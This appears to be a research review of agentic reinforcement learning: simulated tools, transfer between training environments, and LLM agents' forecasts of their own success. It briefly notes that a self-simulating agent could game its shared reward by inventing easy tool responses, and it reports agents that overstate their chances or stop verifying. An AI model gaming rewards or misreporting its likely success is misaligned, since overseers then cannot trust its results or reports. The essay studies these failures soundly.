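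The simulator was designed to leave details out of its search results, so its agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt. The agent trained with the live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real results often contained enough information. The simulator thus made its agent more thorough by misrepresenting what a search returns. This success is evidence that the training transferred to a real system, but not that the agent learned more accurately what its searches do.

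*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the agent simulate its own tools. During training, one model writes a tool call, generates the response, and then acts on it, with no external environment responding to its actions. A checking program or a larger language model scores the attempt, and GRPO trains the model as both agent and simulated tool.

An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0 to 36.7 percent on tau-squared, the customer-service benchmark, and from 11.4 to 16.0 percent on VitaBench, which covers tasks such as food delivery and travel. A 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.6 and 1.2 points on these benchmarks, and its success rate on function calls over several turns fell from 37.3 to 29.6 percent.

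If the model has learned something false about a tool, its simulated response will probably contain the same mistake, and only the scorer can correct it. The shared reward also creates a risk, because the model can get a higher reward by generating responses that make the task easy. The improvement on outside benchmarks suggests that this didn't ruin the training. More likely, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to make better use of what it had already learned about tools, with some guidance from the scorer.

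There is less evidence from simulated graphical interfaces. The successful Qwen experiments trained agents on tool calls, searches and general digital workflows, not on simulated desktop or phone screens. In MCPMark's two browser categories, the success rate stayed at zero in one and rose from 33.3 to 38.1 percent in the other, apparently because the agent completed one more task out of 21.

The Qwen team suggests using simulators for irreversible operations, which would be too dangerous to practice on a live system. Real recordings of these operations are also likely to be the scarcest. A simulator's predictions may therefore be based on the least data for the actions whose consequences matter most, and developers can't safely correct those predictions by letting the agent try the actions on a live system.

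## How far the training carries over to unfamiliar environments

Agents in several of the earlier experiments got better at tasks they had not practised. ByteDance's agent practised mostly in browsers but also improved on desktop tasks, and learning to predict Forth output usually made Prime Intellect's agents better at Wordle. But at least three different things can carry over from one environment to another, and we can't tell from a higher score which of them did.

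Agentic reinforcement learning can teach a model facts about one environment, such as that `pip install yaml` fails and `pip install pyyaml` works. It can also teach habits, such as running the test again after every change, or general causal knowledge, such as that a new setting may have no effect until a program restarts. Facts about a package installer are useless in an online store, but habits and general causal knowledge might help there.

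The passive-training objection concerns what an agent knows about the effects of its actions, but an agent canaise its score through habit without knowing those effects. For example, it can always rerun a test without being able to predict whether the test will pass. Researchers would have to ask agents to predict outcomes in the new environment to distinguish habits from knowledge. ECHO's agents predicted output better on unfamiliar tasks, but they were still working in a terminal. The two main studies of transfer between different environments measured only how well the agents performed.

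### One environment for training and four for testing

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, the simulated store; ALFWorld, the household game; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items as in Minecraft; and BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a small grid world. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100.

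| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

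On average, this model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 points where it trained and 3.3 in the others. For example, training on WebShop raised the smaller model's score there by 72.6 points and its scores in the other environments by an average of 6.3.

Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in other environments were higher than before training and 12 were lower. Many of the differences are small, and each apparently comes from a single training run, so some are probably due to chance.

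The training carried over much better to new tasks in the same environment than to new environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on easy WebShop purchases, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Knowing how WebShop's search and buttons work is as useful for hard purchases as for easy ones, but so is the habit of issuing commands that WebShop accepts, and the scores can't show how much of the gain came from each.

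### Background knowledge and the form of actions

Xi and colleagues attribute the differences in transfer to how much an environment depends on background knowledge and to the form of its observations and actions. Training in other environments helped the larger model most on BabyAI, where it raised the score by an average of 10.6 points. It made no difference on SearchQA and lowered the score on ALFWorld by 1.4 points. BabyAI requires little knowledge of the world. SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only actions in exactly the right form and give little feedback, and ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command.

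This explanation is incomplete. TextCraft was also fairly easy to transfer to, with an average gain of 4.2 points, yet the researchers classify it the same way as ALFWorld on every property, including strictness and how little world knowledge it requires.

The clearest case of helpful transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised the larger model's score by 18.5 points and the smaller model's by 7.7. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pastes the shopper's whole request into the search bar and gets irrelevant products, while the agent trained on SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right item. The trained agent seems to have carried over a habit of searching this way, since SearchQA has no shopping pages and can't have taught it what WebShop's buttons do.

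The worst decline was in the larger model, whose WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI tells the agent at every step which actions are available, and none of the other four environments does. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and couldn't produce valid actions without it. But the smaller model trained with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Dependence on the list may well be part of the cause, but it can't by itself explain why the two models' WebShop scores moved in opposite directions.

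The training doesn't seem to have taught the agents to check their results reliably. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the trained agents' failures into eight types. In every setting, the agent became sure it had the answer and stopped verifying in more than 10 percent of the failures. They don't report the same breakdown for the untrained models, so it's unclear whether training made this more or less common.

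### Adding more environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model mostly kept what it had learned in the first environment. Its score there fell by an average of 2 points, and the largest drop was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

Final scores in the second environment were lower than those from training there alone in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20, so the paper's description of them as matching or exceeding those scores is generous. Experience in one environment thus gave the model no lasting advantage when it later trained in another, though it may have learned faster at first.

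Training in a second environment hardly improved transfer to the remaining three either, with an average gain of 3.8 points compared with 3.4 after training in one. Results varied widely between pairs of training environments. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, while training in TextCraft and then BabyAI lowered it to 23.0.

Training in all five environments together gave about the same results as training in them one after another. This is useful to a developer who knows where an agent will work, since one model can learn all five. The comparison does not measure transfer to unfamiliar environments, because all five were used in training.

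### Environments that do less damage

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of training environment a developer should choose without knowing what work the agent will eventually do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or ScienceWorld (a text game about science experiments).

The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so it had little ability there for training elsewhere to damage. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. One was trained with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other was trained to imitate expert play in ScienceWorld and attempts by an earlier version of the model in ALFWorld and WebShop. Some of the test environments were already familiar to the agents, so the study is as much about forgetting as about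 transfer. The table gives success rates in percent for the model that began with imitation, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained in | Gain there (points) | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 |
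| ScienceWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | |

After training in one environment, all twelve scores in other environments fell. Liu and colleagues write that training on Sokoban generalizes better to ScienceWorld than training on the more realistic ALFWorld, but success in ScienceWorld fell after both, from 18.0 percent to 13.0 after Sokoban and 10.0 after ALFWorld. Training on WebShop reduced it slightly less than either.

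The action format is a less plausible explanation for these losses than for BabyAI's effect, because all four environments gave the agent a list of permitted actions.

Liu and colleagues link the smaller losses to two properties of the training environment. Information richness is the number of characters the agent has to read at each step, which averages 3,114 in Sokoban, 3,063 in WebShop, 2,851 in ScienceWorld and 1,572 in ALFWorld. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long plan, measured as the average length of an attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps. Sokoban averages 44.0 steps, ScienceWorld 43.5, ALFWorld 42.0 and WebShop 33.9. They argue that training on Sokoban does little harm because the agent must keep picking out what matters in a long description and plan several moves ahead, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. ALFWorld resembles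 ScienceWorld on the surface but requires less reading.

Neither measure captures its property well. A six-by-six Sokoban board contains little information, and much of Liu and colleagues' example prompt consists of fixed rules. The planning measure mostly reflects how often the starting model fails. If the model solved 14 percent of the Sokoban puzzles, as in the table, failures alone account for 43 of the 44 steps. With only four environments, many other properties could fit the ranking, and the researchers call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

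They tested one rival explanation, that the more a model learns in the environment it trains on, the more it forgets in others. Sokoban training had improved performance on Sokoban by only 35.7 points, compared with ALFWorld training's 60.6 on ALFWorld, so they doubled the Sokoban training, which raised its gain to 68.4. WebShop success was then 36.9 percent, still well above the 30.5 percent after ALFWorld training. But ScienceWorld success had fallen to 9.7 percent, about the same as after ALFWorld training, so Sokoban's advantage on ScienceWorld disappeared once the agent had learned a comparable amount from each.

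### Irrelevant details in the observations

Liu and colleagues also tested information richness directly by adding text irrelevant to the task. In half of the training attempts, an ALFWorld agent might read about a greasy spoon or a cracked bowl it didn't need, and WebShop pages contained extra advertisements and products. The rules, goals and rewards stayed the same.

With the added text, success in other environments was higher in 11 of 15 comparisons, lower in three and unchanged in one. Some differences were substantial. For the starting model with early WebShop practice, WebShop success after Sokoban training was 24.8 percent with the text and 15.0 percent without it. For the model that began with imitation, ALFWorld success after WebShop training was 25.8 percent with the text and 17.0 percent without it. This last case was the only one of the 15 in which the agent did better than before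 reinforcement learning, so the added text mainly reduced the losses in other environments.

This result is good evidence that habits can affect transfer. A description of a greasy spoon contains nothing about what the agents' actions do, so the agents can't have learned more about the effects of their actions from it. More likely, they learned to look for the relevant part of an observation instead of relying on where it usually appears.

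### Earlier imitation and written reasoning

Imitation before reinforcement learning protected some abilities but left others vulnerable. After training on Sokoban, the model that had only practised briefly in WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent success there, while the model that had also imitated WebShop attempts fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. Liu and colleagues took those attempts from the model's own earlier version and didn't select the successful ones. Imitating even mediocre first-person play can apparently help preserve an ability.

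The pattern reversed on Sokoban, which the imitation data did not include. After WebShop training, Sokoban success was nearly unchanged without the imitation phase (12.5 to 12.8 percent) but fell with it (14.1 to 9.0 percent). Liu and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a broad mixture of demonstrations if they don't know which environments an agent will face.

Writing out reasoning before each action seems to matter more in new environments than in familiar ones. The model that began with imitation and then trained on ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop 30.5 percent of the time with written reasoning and 1.0 percent without it. When it trained on Sokoban, leaving out the reasoning raised its gain on the puzzle from 35.7 points to 60.7 but lowered its ALFWorld success from 20.0 percent to 9.2 percent.

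Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents trained without reasoning may have learned patterns that work only in the training environment. But these agents were also tested without reasoning, and the researchers don't report how the starting models perform that way, so part of the gap could have existed before training. There were also exceptions to the gap. For example, after WebShop training, success on Sokoban was higher without reasoning for both starting models.

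### Hundreds of environments

Five environments are few, and an agent can memorize the one it practises in. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 artificial environments that a language model wrote as working programs, each with its own database and about 35 tools. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 of them made it much worse on outside benchmarks. Training it on 100 instead made it better, and training it on 526 improved it further.

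Training on the 526 environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3, a function-calling test, from 53.8 to 65.9 percent. The model gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few calls but only 1.1 on those that need the most. Before training, it had done worse on the simplest tasks than on the medium ones, which suggests that something other than difficulty caused its failures.

The format of the tool calls is a likely cause. *Agent World Model* used a common standard for connecting models to tools in both training and testing, and an invalid call during training ended the attempt with a penalty. Training raised success on single-turn calls to invented tools from 59.6 to 80.4 percent. *Agent-World* (2026), a separate project, tested the same untrained and trained models on this category with its own software and measured 90.2 percent for both. The untrained model could evidently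 already make these calls but had trouble with the unfamiliar format.

Some of the improvement was of a different kind. On tau-squared, the customer-service benchmark, *Agent World Model* measured a rise from 26.4 to 33.5 percent for the same model, and *Agent-World* measured a rise from 26.2 to 34.4 percent. A gain that persists when the testing software changes is better evidence of transfer, though it could still come from habits.

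*Agent-World* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978, with most of the improvement in the first 500. The score at zero is that of Qwen3-8B before this training. The full training also included imitation of 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, so the 20-point gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

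The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to isolate when a model receives extra rounds of it. After each round, a diagnostic program identified the environments where the agent was weak, and the agent practised on new tasks there. Two rounds raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 29.5 to 38.1 percent on database tasks from outside the training environments. This transfer effect is much larger than Xi and colleagues usually saw, and the model had started from broad training instead of a single game.

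### Larger models

Developers of much larger models also report transfer, although they disagree about which environments produce it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training a model with about 670 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 4,417 tasks in 1,827 artificial environments. Each environment has its own tools, such as tools for finding hotels and restaurants within a traveller's budget. Training only on these tasks substantially improved the model on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were absent from training. A version trained by reinforcement learning only on coding and search did not improve on those benchmarks.

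The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a model with 309 billion parameters. Its coding agent trained across about 120,000 environments and also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Both reports present these results as curves without repeated runs, and their training started from different models, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

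The numbers of environments in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* aren't comparable. The MiMo coding agent always uses the same three tools, to run commands, edit files and finish, so a new environment is mostly a new software repository. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a new environment comes with a new set of tools. This gives agents more practice with unfamiliar actions, which the tool-use benchmarks require.

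The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on tens of thousands of environments from more than 20 domains. Mixing domains raised the average task completion rate, most of all in the hardest environments. The training also deliberately included noise, because real tools are unreliable. The noise makes it harder for an agent to rely on how a particular environment usually looks.

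Given these results, we can't safely conclude from the small models that agentic reinforcement learning barely transfers, because a small model trained in one game is a poor guide to a large model trained in thousands of environments. But the larger studies also measure success, so they don't show whether the agents learned more about the effects of actions in general or became better at reading tool descriptions and keeping track of a task.

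### New combinations and new rules

An agent that has learned how to use each tool may still fail when a task requires several together. *ToolSpace* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained by earlier methods in many separate environments, scored below 10 on long tasks that span several environments. It concludes that these models had learned the form of a tool call but not how to combine tools. Its own 35-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 on AutomationBench, one of these tests, compared with 8.2 for the model it was trained from. Reinforcement learning made a modest contribution, raising the average over seven benchmarks from 41.0 after imitation alone to 43.2.

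*CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents directly on tasks that combine environments. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all improved on new combinations of familiar environments. The two larger models also improved on tasks that need 24 to 28 tool calls, after training on tasks that need at most 14. The smallest model got worse at longer tasks late in training. An agent could do well on new combinations by reusing facts about each environment, so this kind of transfer doesn't require general causal knowledge.

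An environment with different rules would be a harder test. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more tasks in one fixed world teach an agent to do well in that world, which is a different objective from doing well on average across worlds with different rules. Suppose an agent has practised in stores where clicking "Save" takes effect at once, and then works in one where changes wait for a manager's approval. It could not have learned this rule from its earlier practice, however long that lasted. But the ability to discover the rule could carry over, much as Lampinen and colleagues' passive learners discovered new causal networks by experimenting.

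Such a test could separate the three kinds of transfer if researchers recorded the agent's predictions as well as its success. An agent that relied on old facts would keep expecting its changes to appear immediately. An agent with a habit of checking would notice that they hadn't appeared, but might just click "Save" again. An agent with general causal knowledge should be able to predict, after a few observations, that the next change will wait for approval too.

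## Whether agents can predict their own success

A database migration, which changes the structure of a database already in use, can fail halfway. An agent can learn this from other people's accounts, because anyone's migration can fail this way. But how often the agent's own migrations fail depends on its skill and typical errors. An agent that has learned only the general risk might make a backup, while one that has learned that it gets a third of its migrations wrong might ask a person to check the script first.

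Most of the experiments so far tested what agents know about their environment. For example, the prediction test that Shrivastava and colleagues gave ECHO's agents used another model's commands. Asking agents to forecast their own success is a better test of the knowledge in premise 2 of the passive-training objection, because the correct answer depends on who acts. If one model has a 20 percent chance of completing a database task and another has a 70 percent chance, neither can work out its own chance just from knowing how databases work. But an agent can still forecast fairly well without knowing its own abilities, by recognizing tasks that are hard for everyone.

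### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes three. If it gave each task a 30 percent chance of success beforehand, its forecasts are well calibrated, meaning they match how often it succeeds, but they don't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. If it instead gave 90 percent to the three tasks it completed and 80 percent to the seven it failed, its forecasts discriminate perfectly, because every success has a higher forecast than every failure. They are also badly calibrated, because they average 83 percent while the agent's success rate is 30 percent.

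Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping similar forecasts and averaging the gap between forecast and success rate across groups, weighted by group size. This calibration error is 0 for the first set of forecasts and 0.59 for the second (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8). They measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The first set scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and the second scores 1.

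### Forecasts before, during and after an attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable models generally did not forecast better, except in the Claude family, where they tended to be less overconfident and better at making this distinction.

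Ten OpenAI and Claude models then attempted 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and forecast their chance of success again after every call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. By the end, only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail than they had been after the first call. The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they would complete, which improved this discrimination at first, but their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly caught up.

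*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from around the end of 2025 on 100 harder repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model made the forecasts. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished patch. In another version, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its forecast. The table gives average forecasts and actual success in percent.

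| Model | Actual success | Before | Three-quarters through | After, ordinary review | After, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Midway through, the agents' confidence fell by nearly as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop is weak evidence of growing awareness of trouble. Three-quarters of the way through, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.49 at the one-quarter point to 0.64 at the three-quarter point.

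Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the predictions either. AUROC was slightly lower after the attempt than before it for all three models (0.58 against 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex), although 100 tasks are too few to establish such small differences. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a browser. The model first forecast a 45 percent chance of success, because it might not know the exact name the browser engine uses. After reviewing a plausible-looking patch, it raised its forecast to 82 percent, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a coherent patch distracts the model from the original difficulty.

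The bug hunt reduced overconfidence, but rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary forecasts to fit its record worked better for that model. Rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug hunt cut it to 0.30. Such rescaling can't improve discrimination, because it doesn't change how the forecasts rank the tasks.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) also reports overconfidence on long tasks. Halfway through, agents put their chance of success at 77 percent on average, but they succeeded 31 percent of the time. By the end, their average forecast was still 65 percent.

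### Learning from failure within a conversation

An agent that overestimates itself might correct this after failing a few times. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each to write a short Python program. A model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half, and accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the model's context.

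Every model's average forecast remained above 50 percent, even after the model had failed about half of its contracts. Some models still became more cautious. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 changed little and kept earning roughly nothing.

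These models barely improved at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they could not. They did become more selective, which helped because their forecasts already separated the two kinds of task slightly. Barkan and colleagues also found that all the models chose sensibly given their own forecasts, so the losses came from overly high forecasts. The experiment did not change the models' weights, so a model would start the next series as overconfident as before.

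### Forecasts about oneself and about another model

If a model has special knowledge of its own performance, it should predict its own results better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice exam questions. Llama3-70B was trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was trained on the same data to predict Llama's results. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for Qwen's. When the models could also see the answer being judged, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

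Access to past results improved predictions more than being the model whose success was predicted. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was right 82.0 percent of the time when predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct after training on the records of eight models, compared with 79.2 percent after training on Llama-3.1-8B's record alone. Other models' successes and failures can therefore improve predictions about a particular model, presumably because models find many of the same questions hard.

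This overlap also makes special self-knowledge difficult to detect. If two models mostly fail the same questions, a good forecast for one is also a good forecast for the other, so special self-knowledge can be detected only on questions where their results differ. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports a similar tie using probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. On full sets of mathematics questions, probes of a model's own activity predicted its correctness no better than probes of another model's activity. On factual questions, the two kinds of probe performed comparably for two of three models.

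Probes can also predict an agent's success. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) found that probes of internal activity did better on Bash, SQL and Python tasks than methods based on the agents' text. An agent may therefore carry information about its chances that it doesn't state, though a probe could be detecting how hard the task is for any model.

The only comparison for agents is a small one by Kaddour and colleagues, with 25 patches per condition. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74 percent chance of success and Gemini's patches 51 percent. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91 percent and its own 72 percent. GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, so both models' ratings may reflect a real difference in quality rather than favouritism by GPT. The sample is too small to show whether either model was better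 at identifying its own failures than the other model's.

### Why an outcome reward doesn't pay for accurate forecasts

An agent that fails gets a reward of 0 whether it expected to succeed or fail. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prospective Hindsight* that ordinary agentic reinforcement learning therefore makes the same kind of update whether or not the agent expected the result.

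Having the agent write down a forecast doesn't fix this and can make things worse. Suppose that in the earlier group of eight attempts with two successes, the agent starts each attempt by stating its chance of success. It happens to write 90 percent before both successes and 25 percent before the six failures. The advantage is +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure, so GRPO makes "90" more likely and "25" less likely, even though the agent completes this task 25 percent of the time. If the forecasts were unrelated to the results, these updates would cancel on average, and a bad forecast would stay as it was.

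Reward can also make a model more confident by making it more decisive. It had a similar effect on Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle players, whose choices became sharper without any sign of better beliefs. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model became more accurate but also more overconfident, with its average confidence rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They argue that a reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response, so training removes the variation that would indicate doubt. However, the experiment used mathematics problems, which have no environment that responds to the model's actions.

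### The same model before and after training

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports the closest test for agents. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent played ALFWorld, the household game, and at every step stated its chance of completing the chore. In one version of the training, it earned rewards only for completing chores and for writing its forecast in the right format. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to 0.708, well within the margin of error, and calibration error rose from 0.419 to 0.429. But the agent's success rate didn't improve (20.1 percent before training, 18.8 percent after), so this version shows little about how forecasts change when training makes an agent more competent.

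In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a 3-billion-parameter model's confidence before and after reinforcement learning improved its use of tools, on questions it got wrong both times. For a search agent, confidence rose from 0.901 to 0.948 on one set of factual questions and from 0.911 to 0.967 on another. For an agent that ran Python code to solve mathematics problems, it fell on all three sets, for example from 0.915 to 0.868 on the 2024 problems of AIME, a school mathematics competition. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the agents differed because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

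That would mean the kind of outcome an agent gets during training affects what it learns about its own reliability. But the two agents also differed in their tasks and training methods. The model gave its confidence after answering. The measure covers only wrong answers, so it can't show whether the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues report that a model's predictions of its own success improved greatly during training, even without a reward for forecasts. On science questions, the share of predicted successes that turned out to be failures fell from 75.3 to 34.2 percent. However, in the one run they break down, the model rarely predicted failure at any stage of training. A model that always predicts success will improve on this measure just by succeeding more often, so the drop is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

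The effect of successful agentic reinforcement learning on an agent's forecasts of its own success is therefore still unmeasured. To measure it, researchers could have one model forecast its own results and another model's on the same tasks, before and after such training. If only its forecasts about itself improved, the training would have taught it something specific to its own performance.

### Rewarding the forecast itself

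Developers can pay for accurate forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast earns the most on average. The commonest is based on the Brier score. If the agent states a probability *c*, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its reward is

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

An agent that succeeds 25 percent of the time scores 0.81 on average if it forecasts a 0.25 chance of success, but only 0.39 if it forecasts 0.9. It scores 0.75 if it forecasts certain failure, so underestimating its chances also lowers its score.

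When Hathidara added rewards of this kind to the ALFWorld training, calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version. This drop doesn't by itself show that the agent learned to tell which attempts would succeed. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to successful ones, and an agent could get a calibration error near zero by always writing 5.7 percent. Better evidence is that the agent's predictions over the first three steps distinguished successful attempts from failed ones more accurately, with AUROC rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The agent's success rate stayed about the same.

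The agent had mostly learned which chores it would fail. It did not become detectably better at telling good attempts at the same chore from bad ones. In TextWorld, another text game, it improved at this in the early steps, and its success rate rose from 14.6 to 26.2 percent.

Paying for forecasts can weaken the incentive to succeed. Xuan and colleagues gave search agents 1 point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. An honest agent with probability *p* of being correct then earns on average

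*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to this reward, compared with 0.1 under a plain reward for correctness. The agent therefore gains little from getting slightly better at hard questions. This may help explain why the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one question set fell from 43.1 to 22.3 percent, even as its calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.091. Xuan and colleagues changed the formula so that any correct answer earns at least 1 point and any wrong answer at most 0. With the new formula, accuracy was higher, at 45.5 percent, but so was calibration error, at 0.303.

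Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying one reward to the tokens that solve the problem and another to the tokens that state the confidence. On mathematics problems, this matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

Zhang and colleagues ask the model whether its action will succeed, then give extra weight in the update to attempts where its prediction was wrong. They don't reward the predictions themselves. In conversations with a simulated user, this method raised the share of correct predictions from 83.5 percent with GRPO to 87.8 percent. At a stronger setting, the model predicted failure almost every time and was still right 84.0 percent of the time, so the best result was only slightly better than always predicting failure.

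Hathidara's agent made more informative forecasts even at its first step, before the game had responded to any of its actions. AUROC at that step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The agent must have learned to connect a chore's description with its own past results on similar chores, and an ordinary outcome reward doesn't encourage this use of first-person action-outcome data. However, it may have learned only which chores are hard for any model of its size, since Hathidara didn't test its forecasts against another agent's results.
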